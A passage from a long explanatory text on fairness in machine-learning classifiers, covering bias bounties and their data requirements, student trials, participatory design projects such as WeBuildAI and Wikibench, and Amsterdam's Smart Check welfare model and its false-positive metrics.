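The proof uses the true error rates, but a holdout set provides only estimates. To leave a margin for error, Globus-Harris and colleagues' program accepts a pair if the measured value of μΔ is at least 3ε/4. If the holdout set is large enough to keep every estimate within ε/4 of the truth, then every accepted repair lowers the true overall error by at least ε/2, and no rejected repair would have lowered it by ε or more. Since an accepted repair may now lower the error by only ε/2, the limit on the number of accepted repairs rises to 2/ε.

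With ε = 0.02, a repair has to lower the measured overall error by 1.5 percentage points. The repair that cut the error by two thirds for 5% of the data would not qualify. For a group that makes up 6% of the data, a repair has to lower the group's error rate by 25 points. No repair for a group that makes up 1% of the data can qualify, because even if the model were wrong about every member and *h* were always right, the overall error would fall by only one point.

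An entrant might get around this by combining several small groups in one *g*, if a single *h* improves on the current model across all of them. Otherwise the organizers have to choose a smaller ε, and that quickly increases the amount of data they need. If entrants make up to U submissions and the organizers accept a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the paper's bound on the size of the holdout set is

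n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With ε = 0.02, 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 65 × 10.6 / 0.000008, or about 86 million labelled examples. Hardly any organization could collect that many. Halving ε to 0.01 would multiply the figure by eight.

Most of the 86 million examples are needed because the same holdout set is used repeatedly. By the same argument, checking a single pair that the entrant fixed in advance requires about 295,000. But entrants learn something about the holdout set from every acceptance or rejection, and someone who submits hundreds of variations can end up with a program that fits chance patterns in the set and does no better on new data. To prevent this, the proof counts every possible sequence of verdicts and makes the guarantee hold for all of them. At most 2/ε verdicts can be acceptances, so there are relatively few such sequences, and the required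 number of examples grows slowly with the number of submissions. Allowing 10,000 submissions instead of 1,000 raises it from 86 million to about 105 million.

The bound covers the worst case, in which entrants deliberately exploit the verdicts, programs can be arbitrarily complex, and estimates are as noisy as possible. Checking a repair made in good faith usually takes far less holdout data. In the example with 5% of the data, only comments in that subgroup can affect the result, so with 10,000 holdout comments the standard error is at most about 0.22 percentage points. An improvement of a full point would be easy to detect, provided the entrant hadn't used earlier verdicts to find it. Globus-Harris and colleagues also note that adding random noise to the check could reduce the bound by a factor of √(1/ε), about seven in this case. Organizers who use a smaller holdout set than the bound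 requires may still get good results, but they lose the guarantee.

### Protecting groups that earlier repairs helped

Subgroups can overlap, so a repair for one group may harm another that an earlier entrant had helped. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 holdout comments are in a certain dialect, and an accepted repair has reduced the mistakes on them to 200. Someone then submits a repair for the 4,000 short comments, 1,000 of which are in the dialect, and this repair could increase the mistakes on the dialect comments.

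| Mistakes | Before the second repair | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Short comments in the dialect | 100 | 300 |
| Other short comments | 800 | 200 |
| All comments in the dialect | 200 | 400 |

The second repair removes 400 mistakes overall, or four percentage points, so the program accepts it. But the error rate for the dialect has doubled from 10% to 20%.

To prevent this, the program tests every group from an earlier repair against every earlier version of the model, as if an entrant had submitted the pair. It finds that the version before the second repair makes 200 fewer mistakes on the dialect, a difference of two percentage points in overall error, which is enough to pass when ε is 0.02. The program then adds a rule at the front of the model that uses the earlier version for comments in the dialect. The model again makes 200 mistakes on those comments, and other short comments keep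 their improvement. The result is a list of questions about group membership, each of which leads either to a submitted *h* or back to an earlier point in the list. Globus-Harris and colleagues call it a pointer decision list.

These automatic repairs also count toward the limit of 2/ε, so they must eventually stop. But the extra checks raise the bound on the size of the holdout set in the example from 86 million to about 142 million.

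The guarantee protects small groups only weakly. A repaired group's error rate will never exceed its lowest earlier level by more than ε/μ, where μ is the group's share of the data. With ε = 0.02, that allows a rise of 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of the data, and of 40 points for a group that makes up 5%. A group that nobody has submitted has no protection. In one of the researchers' tests, on income data from Oregon, the error for Native people rose significantly after repairs for young and middle-aged people, before anyone had introduced a repair for Native people.

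The order of submissions also matters. The researchers ran the method twice on employment data from New York, introducing the same 11 demographic groups in a different order each time. The final overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points. Repeated training runs can produce similar differences, but this one resulted from the order of the repairs.

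### The link to multicalibration

The bounty method borrows from research on multicalibration, which requires a model's scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, even when the groups overlap. Overall calibration is a much weaker requirement. In the example with groups A and B, 20% of all comments are toxic, so a useless model that gives every comment a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated overall. It is not multicalibrated for A and B, because its scores are 10 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B.

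Developers can adjust an existing model until it is multicalibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. Globus-Harris and colleagues wanted to do the same for error rates, and they give two reasons why both are possible. A Bayes optimal model already meets both requirements, so moving toward it doesn't require giving up accuracy. The developer can also keep adding parts to the model instead of choosing the best compromise from a fixed family of models.

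Working group by group can still take more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, reaching a multicalibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For ε = 0.02, ignoring constants, that is 125,000 examples instead of 2,500. For a small, fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is enough. The bounty's bound also contains 1/ε³, but the theorem is about calibration and doesn't prove that a bounty needs that much data.

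Multicalibration has the same difficulty with small groups. The usual measure multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of the data, so a group that makes up 1% of the data can contribute at most 0.01, however wrong its scores are.

### Faults that no submission can repair

Globus-Harris and colleagues say that their method can't correct for unrepresentative data or missing features. If all the Black writers in the holdout set are young graduates, a filter might do well on their comments and badly on those of other Black writers, and no submission would reveal the problem. If the filter sees each comment without the conversation around it, no *h* can recognize an insult that depends on the previous message. A bounty can still suggest where to collect more data. If many people have tried to lower a group's error rate and it remains high, the data probably lacks something.

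The method also assumes the labels are correct. If a majority vote has labeled veiled insults to lesbians as acceptable, an *h* that flags those insults will appear to make more mistakes, and the program will reject it. A bounty on the health software that used cost as a proxy for need would have paid people to predict cost more accurately.

### Two trials with students

In the spring of 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues gave a simplified version of the contest to 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in 36 teams on census data. Each team repaired its own copy of a model. These are some of the 15 repairs by one of the most successful teams:

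| Subgroup | Share of data | Error before | Error after | Overall error afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 27.96% |
| Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.03% |
| Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 16.98% |
| Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 16.96% |
| People over 62 | 11.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 16.86% |
| Cases where a classifier expected mistakes | 0.09% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.68% |

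The first two repairs produced nearly all of the reduction in error. They covered men and women, who together made up the whole dataset, so they replaced a weak model with a better one. The other 13 together reduced the overall error by 0.3 points, and each fell far short of the 1.5 points required when ε is 0.02. Some of those small gains may not be real, because the teams could see their holdout error after every attempt and the organizers had left out the protection against overfitting.

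The pilot gave some support for involving people. Teams that combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches got lower errors than teams that relied on automation alone.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial from the spring of 2023, in which teams could improve a shared model. About 45 teams, with a total of 139 students, had just over a month to predict the incomes of people in the southern United States from 485,906 census records. Every submission went to both the shared model and a separate model that contained only that team's repairs.

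The teams made 6,914 submissions, of which 3,137 came from one team that had automated the process. Its submissions clogged the queue, so other teams waited a long time for their results. The shared model accepted only 20 updates, from 11 teams, and a single team made the first seven.

| Typical error in predicted income | Shared model | Best team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | $15,424.70 | $16,052.41 |
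| Validation data, used to accept repairs | $16,900.12 | $16,948.26 |
| Test data, unused until the end | $17,010.49 | $17,012.32 |

The paper calls these figures squared errors, but they make sense only as root mean squared errors in dollars, the measure named in the students' instructions. On the test data, the shared model had the lower error by $1.83, or about 0.01%. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this "a slight improvement but an improvement nonetheless". The difference is too small to show that combining the teams' work helped, because the two models often made quite different predictions. If their predictions typically differed by $1,000, chance alone would produce a gap this large more often than not. The shared model also had an advantage because it started out fairly accurate, while each team's own model started out little better than a guess at the average income.

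The shared model led by $48 on the validation data used to accept or reject repairs, but almost all of that lead disappeared on new data. Some accepted repairs may have fitted chance patterns in the validation set, which had about 73,000 records and was used to test thousands of submissions. The researchers recommend a daily limit on submissions, partly for this reason. When they reran the contest, a lower threshold for acceptance made overfitting worse, and a higher one made the final model less accurate.

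Excluding the automated team, 25.8% of the repairs that people designed by hand were accepted by at least one model, compared with 13.6% of the automated ones. That comparison favors human judgment, but many students chose to target women or Black people because these groups earn less on average. Lower pay doesn't imply that a model makes larger errors. If women earn less and the model has learned this, it can predict their incomes accurately, leaving no error to repair.

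Other teams may have misread the data. Twenty-two teams made 95 submissions that used the question about hearing difficulties, and all 95 selected people *without* hearing difficulties, nearly 98% of the dataset. The census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, which could easily confuse someone who expected 0 and 1. An entrant who had worked with disability statistics might have noticed this. The published comparison covers only overall error, so we can't tell whether predictions improved for any disadvantaged group.

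### Bounties since Twitter's

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programs, all run by American organizations. Twitter's was still the only one in which a company invited the public to examine its own AI tool, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022.

The organizers of Twitter's contest founded a nonprofit called Bias Buccaneers, which ran a $16,000 contest in 2022. Entrants had to build a model that labelled the skin tone, age and perceived gender of computer-generated faces, rather than examine a product. Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of the results, and the group's website no longer worked.

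The US Defense Department held a bias bounty on an open-source chatbot in early 2024, with $24,000 in prizes. In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a participant's account, securingdev calls it "the first-ever AI bias bounty program", but Twitter had held one more than two years earlier. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that a second contest would soon follow, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of one.

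Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, whose team had introduced Twitter's bounty, ran three contests in 2024 with prizes of about $10,000 each:

- Entrants looked for gaps in a collection of prompts that make language models produce false or biased answers, and wrote new prompts to fill them.
- With the counterterrorism company Revontulet, entrants built classifiers to detect extremist propaganda in images, and the advanced level also asked them to try to fool their own classifiers.
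- With the Indian Forest Service, entrants worked on recommending sites for planting trees, or wrote essays about fairness in such recommendations.

Humane Intelligence also worked with the Pentagon to test three language models for military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the test uncovered hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases. Officials disclosed few details. They intended the findings to inform future decisions about using such models.

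The nonprofit's 2026 contest, with another $10,000 in prizes, concerns map data. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) examines whether the American communities most exposed to climate risks are also the worst mapped. Poor mapping could delay ambulances and evacuations. The rules set a closing date of October 31. The ranking depends on how closely entries match the organizers' own estimates of the mapping gaps. Every entry also receives a scorecard on how the gaps differ between, for example, tribal and other areas, but this doesn't affect its rank. A separate $500 prize goes to the best discovery of bias.

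None of these accounts describes a contest that changed a classifier in use. It could still have happened, because companies can also hire the security firm Bugcrowd to run private bias contests, whose results may not be published. But most of the public contests didn't examine a working product. They were useful for finding problems, building datasets and training people.

Companies may hesitate to offer bias bounties because a bounty can look like an admission of bias, attract many poor reports, or reveal that a model needs rebuilding from scratch. Kayser-Bril adds that the people harmed by bias are often not the paying customers, and that regulators have done little to make companies care. The average payment for a security flaw was over $10,000 at the time, more than Twitter's entire prize fund.

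The contests have also had a narrow range of winners. Kucenko and colleagues found that most had technical backgrounds, often in AI, even when the organizers said that no coding was necessary. People from the affected groups may have other reasons to stay away. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives identified the risks of being outed and of having to read abuse, and questioned whether a company should run a contest about its own failures when nothing obliges it to act on the results. The researchers who ran the workshop concluded that bias bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them.

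## What affected communities get to decide

If a community owned a bias bounty, its members could decide which faults to look for and what should happen to the classifier afterward. Developers rarely give outsiders that much control and usually ask them only for labels or opinions.

### Degrees of participation

Suppose a website is planning a comment filter and invites lesbian users to help, because its last filter blocked reclaimed slurs and let veiled insults through. Depending on the project, these users might be able to:

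- label comments that the developers will use for training
- comment on a design that the developers have drawn up
- write the annotators' guidelines, or the tests that the filter must pass
- choose between trade-offs, such as blocking fewer harmless comments or catching more insults
- refuse the filter altogether

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides this range into four modes. Project leaders *consult* people by asking for their preferences, *include* them by letting them discuss existing options, and *collaborate* with them by drawing up the options together. In the fourth mode, participants *own* the project, shaping the process and deciding the outcome. By this standard, a vote on trade-offs gives people little power if the developers wrote all the options and every option includes a filter.

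Delgado and colleagues applied the scheme to 80 research papers about participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What participants did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influenced the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
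| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for descriptions of AI systems that somebody had designed, so they would seldom have included a project that a community stopped at the outset. This selection method doesn't explain why so few participants influenced the models, where most decisions about error rates are made.

Some projects used stand-ins instead of the affected people, such as teachers who played the part of children. Others trained a model on each person's preferences and used its predictions in place of that person's answers. This saves time, but the predictions can be wrong when people change their minds.

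### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this last approach with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers often chose the destination for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly, but this might mean longer drives.

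The researchers recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who volunteered together as one. Over a year, they built the algorithm like this:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people connected with the charity had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and the time since an organization's last donation.
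2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organizations and chose which should get a donation. A program then found the weights that best explained the answers, so that an organization's score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + … and so on for the other factors.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and later chose between the two models. Ten preferred the trained model and five preferred their rules.
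4. For every donation, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations, and the models vote.
5. A dispatcher sees the 12 organizations with the most votes and makes the final choice.

The Borda rule combines the models' rankings by giving an option no points for last place and one more point for each place above it. Suppose one model ranks a school first, a shelter second and a pantry third, and another ranks the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. The school gets 2 + 0 points, the shelter 1 + 2 and the pantry 0 + 1, so the shelter wins. The rule favors an option that many people find acceptable over one that a few people strongly prefer.

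The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff models and eight from recipient organizations, so each staff model had about five times the weight of a recipient organization's.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

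| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if all organizations get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making trips longer. But it was compared with busy dispatchers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of participation. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so the preferences of 23 people weren't needed to distribute donations more equally. Participation may have done more to direct food to poor areas, because the staff's models put most weight on travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted the factors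 more evenly. To measure that, the researchers would have had to run an algorithm built from the staff's models alone.

How well the models represented their makers is also uncertain. On 50 new comparisons, the trained models matched their makers' choices between 56% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One staff member thought mostly about travel time when comparing pairs but about poverty and income when writing rules, so her vote would have depended on which method the researchers used.

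The charity's algorithm ranks options instead of sorting them into categories, so it is only an analogy for classifiers. A publisher could ask users to compare pairs of filters rather than pairs of pantries. One filter might wrongly flag 60 harmless comments and miss 60 toxic ones, while another might wrongly flag 30 and miss 100. Models fitted to the answers could then vote on the threshold. If most of the wrong flags affected a small group, though, everyone else could outvote its members, as they can on a simulated jury. The choice of voting weights would therefore matter as much as it did for the charity.

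### Wikipedia editors who made their own test

Wikipedia uses classifiers to find edits that damage articles, so that volunteers can undo them. Editors labeled the training data for one of these, ORES, on a separate website, with a single person judging each edit. The Wikimedia Foundation developed a replacement, Revert-Risk, and trained it on records of which edits other people had undone. Revert-Risk did better than ORES in the developers' tests on such records.

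Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, a tool that lets editors create the test themselves. Twelve English Wikipedia editors in nine countries used it for a week. While checking recent edits as usual, they chose some to include and recorded whether each one damaged the article, whether the writer had acted in good faith, and how confident they were. The first label an edit received became its primary label. Anyone could then change the primary label or start a discussion, but each editor's own label stayed on record. The tool didn't take a majority vote, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle disputes by discussion.

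The group collected 757 edits, 57% of which had labels from at least two people. Discussion sometimes supplied knowledge that a vote would have missed. An editor in Italy saw no harm in a picture added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee, until an editor in Singapore left a note explaining that it showed a company logo and broke copyright.

The editors also rewrote the researchers' one-line definition of damage because they had disagreed about whether adding too many links damages an article. The new definition excludes edits that make an article neither better nor worse. The editors removed edits that only administrators could see so anyone could check the whole dataset. They attached a statement that the edits were not a representative sample and that any other use on Wikipedia would need strong agreement first.

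To check the new labels, Kuo and colleagues compared them with the old website's labels on 90 edits. The two sets differed on 33. Five other editors, who hadn't seen either set, discussed these 33 edits and agreed more often with the new labels. The test was small, but it supports the idea that a group's discussion reflects the community better than one person working alone.

The ranking of the two classifiers reversed on the editors' test. ORES scored a random damaging edit above a random harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large with 757 edits. The ranking probably reversed because an undone edit is a poor proxy for a damaging one. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an editor who was removing vandalism that the vandal kept restoring. However, ORES had an advantage because it was trained on editors' judgments much like those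 in the test.

A test like this can change which classifier a community adopts, but the study ended before anyone made that decision. The study measured overall performance and didn't compare errors between groups such as new and experienced editors. One participant worried that newcomers would copy the labels of well-known editors, because everyone could see who had chosen each label. If they did, discussion would hide disagreement that separate votes would have recorded.

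### How often researchers ask affected groups

Wikipedia's editors were already organized and used to arguing about rules. Research on hate speech affects people who are harder to gather, and it seldom involves them. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computer science studies of counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts). Using Delgado's modes, it classed six studies as consulting people with a stake in the work and, less certainly, four more as consulting or including them. In 26 studies, the people who labelled or judged the replies were the studies' own authors or other academics, whom some papers described as experts.

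Early on, by contrast, staff of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that fight online hate wrote the replies in an influential dataset and edited machine-written ones in later versions. About half of the 74 studies reused existing data, mostly from these datasets, and often added machine-written text without going back to the NGOs. Years of research can therefore rest on one round of consultation.

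Dinkar and colleagues also held paid focus groups with five British NGOs that work on online abuse of women. The datasets leave out facts that the NGOs wanted to know about a hateful post. They asked how old the post was, because replying to an old one can draw new attention to it. They asked how many followers the writer had, because some would use sarcasm against a popular account but a gentler tone with an isolated young person. They also asked whether the writer knew the victim, because a former partner who spreads private pictures and a crowd of strangers call for different responses.

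Counterspeech systems write text, but the same gap would affect a classifier that decides which posts need a response. If its inputs contain only the words of the post, relabelling can't teach it to tell a former partner from a stranger. In the focus groups, young survivors at one NGO all wanted machine-written replies to be identified as such, but disagreed about whether the program should present itself as a man. The review didn't test whether replies based on the NGOs' advice work better, and all five organizations dealt with the same kind of abuse.

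### Fewer errors or more trust

Participation might make a classifier more accurate for a group or make people more willing to accept it. Evidence for one effect doesn't support the other.

The best evidence that participation reduces errors comes from projects that gave participants little power. In ModelCitizens, retraining a classifier on the targeted groups' labels brought it closer to those groups' judgments, although retraining on outsiders' labels achieved most of the same gain. Reviewers who helped retrain a hate speech filter over four rounds also improved it, but they didn't decide where it would be used. Wikibench gave participants more control, but it changed only how errors were measured.

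*WeBuildAI* provides more evidence about trust. In interviews, participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fair. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, and some came to appreciate how hard the decisions were. The charity's staff also learned that volunteers cared less about short drives than staff had expected.

But these were interviews with people who had spent up to a year working with the researchers, and eight of the original participants had left before the final sessions. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the people building it. People who never met them won't necessarily share that trust. The study left out the clients who eat the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organizations spoke on their behalf. The researchers also didn't interview a comparison group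 that had received the same algorithm without helping to design it.

Participation can also reduce trust. One volunteer saw that the charity's staff gave less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organization less. If her view of the charity's priorities was correct, this was a useful result, even though it would have counted as a failure in a satisfaction survey.

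*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that many benefits of participation, such as new skills or a sense of control, are slow and hard to measure, so a narrow cost-benefit analysis will miss them. This is a fair defense of participation as worthwhile in itself, but a developer who claims that participation has reduced a classifier's bias should still publish its error rates, which can be measured.

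### Unpaid work and decisions already made

A company can use a consultation to claim public support for a plan it never intended to change. As a warning, Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" from "I participate" through "you participate" and ends with "they profit".

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that very many people already take part in machine learning without being asked, for example by identifying objects in pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Companies use the answers to improve their models, usually without paying. Short consultations can also become a performance that planners ignore, as can happen with the public workshops some cities require before approving a building project.

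Paying people doesn't guarantee them any influence. *WeBuildAI* paid $10 an hour, less than ModelCitizens paid its annotators, but only *WeBuildAI* gave people a say in the result. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who take part, as well as forming longer partnerships in which communities help decide what to build.

Even a project that a community runs itself can end up benefiting others. Birhane and colleagues describe a network of more than 400 volunteers who collected and checked translations for African languages and produced 46 benchmarks. Because the results are open, a company with more computing power could build a product from them and owe the volunteers nothing. Māori speakers in New Zealand, by contrast, recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the recordings. They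 insisted that Māori people build any resulting technology and benefit from it directly.

Control over data gives a community bargaining power, but outsiders can't easily check a classifier against data they aren't allowed to see. Wikipedia's editors wanted their data to be public for this reason. A community has good reason to keep its data closed if it mainly fears exploitation, but it will usually do better to publish the data if it mainly wants to expose errors.

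Several researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than none. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Others blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets for the limits, and one observed that participants have lives of their own and can't attend every meeting. Delgado and colleagues reply that a token exercise can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces a serious one.

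Consulting people without giving them authority over a system can be worthwhile, as long as the organizers don't promise more than that. The people interviewed for HateCheck had no power over Perspective, but their concerns became tests that exposed serious faults in it. A company that held the same interviews and then announced that the community had approved its filter would be misleading the public. Delgado and colleagues suggest stating at the start how much authority participants will have, which would make such a claim easier to refute.

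Birhane and colleagues add that participation can't replace democratic government. Voters can't remove a company's advisory panel the way they can remove the politicians who pass a law. A series of workshops isn't enough to legitimize a classifier that helps enforce the law.

### When one model serves many uses

All these projects had a definite purpose and an identifiable community. A general-purpose language model has neither, although a publisher can use one as a comment filter by writing a prompt. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much affected communities can shape them. A few companies control the models and have little reason to share decisions. The models are also supposed to work everywhere, so developers ask the public about abstract principles instead of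 familiar situations. A teacher can say more about a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether an AI system should value respect above clarity.

Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Its developers kept the principles that had broad support and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether to put the individual or the collective good first. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it discards the questions on which a minority most needs to be heard.

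Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the general model. In the middle layer, organizations from one field, such as patients' groups, build shared data, tests and rules. In the surface layer, the people affected by a particular use decide whether they want it. For a program that transcribes medical appointments, a group representing Black patients could collect speech in African American English and check for errors that matter in maternity care. Other groups could do the same for other accents. A local clinic could then use these groups' tests without repeating the work, and its patients and staff could still reject the program.

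The same structure would suit comment filters. LGBTQ+ organizations could maintain a shared set of reclaimed slurs and veiled insults, and each forum could use it to choose a model and a threshold, or to decide against filtering. But the examples in the paper are hypothetical, and someone would have to pay for the middle layer. A forum's refusal protects only that forum, since the developer can still sell the model to others.

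### Who chose the goal

Public authorities could require developers to involve affected people earlier. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026), Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. An audit that begins after a company has chosen the goal can certify that an unfair policy performs well, even if the auditor is honest. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering".

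Their main example is the American health software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. They overstate the remedy by presenting the simulated rise in the Black share of selected patients as what a better label would have achieved. Their argument still holds, because an auditor who had asked why the developers chose cost, and what else they had considered, would have found the fault without comparing error rates.

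A company could answer all four questions truthfully and still keep the goal it wanted. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore say that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it. In its voluntary framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already asks organizations to consult outsiders and to decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights, but only encourages them to involve those people "where appropriate". A political agreement has postponed the relevant duties. Amsterdam did consult its Participation Council about a welfare check, but an advisory body can object to the goal without having the power to change it.

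## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam began designing its welfare check, named Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), in 2019. The classifier scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Data scientists, consultants, welfare recipients, an ethics researcher and journalists all examined it, and the city tried it on real applicants before abandoning it in November 2023. Because these reviewers all examined the same classifier, the case allows a rare comparison of what each found and how much it mattered.

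### What the city wanted

Amsterdam had two bad examples to avoid. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a system called the Fraud Scorecard, which treated parenthood, gender, education and neighborhood as risk factors.

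Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant, and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check would replace the caseworker's initial review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find real problems more often, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city cared more about keeping people out of debt than catching fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay back the excess. In its documents, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

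A flag would only start a review by employees. The city described the procedure in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, which is a public list of government algorithms. One employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

### Fifteen features and 3,400 investigations

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that people can see what raised or lowered a score. The final version used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postal codes. If an application scored above 0.56, an investigator would look at it.

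The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgment was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias.

The training examples also differed from the applications the model would score. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three newsrooms, found that more than 50% of the examples were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Most applicants never look suspicious enough to be investigated, so the model learned from an unusual minority.

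### The Participation Council's advice

In the fall of 2021, the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups who advised the city on welfare. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the journalists. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

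*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on the research site Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also objected that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. And because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it thought processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

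The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. It had also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three had approved. The council's advice improved the list of features but did not affect the decision its members cared about most. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He may have been right, but that was also a reason for the city to ask the council about the goal before spending two years on the design.

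### Which wrong flags to count

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) helps developers choose a fairness measure. When a model selects people for something that can harm them, such as an investigation, the handbook recommends comparing false positives across groups. It offers three ways to do this: the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share.

The Smart Check team chose the false positive share. The city argued that this metric showed how the burden of needless investigations fell on each group, while the false discovery rate mainly measured the model's efficiency.

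In May 2022, the team tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

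| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (flags ÷ all applicants) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people not worth investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but its false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

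The disagreement comes from the groups' different base rates, which we can calculate from the table. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrong flags, so dividing the share by the rate gives the fraction of the group not worth investigating. For Dutch applicants, this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

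| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating and flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating but not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Not worth investigating but flagged | 137 | 177 |
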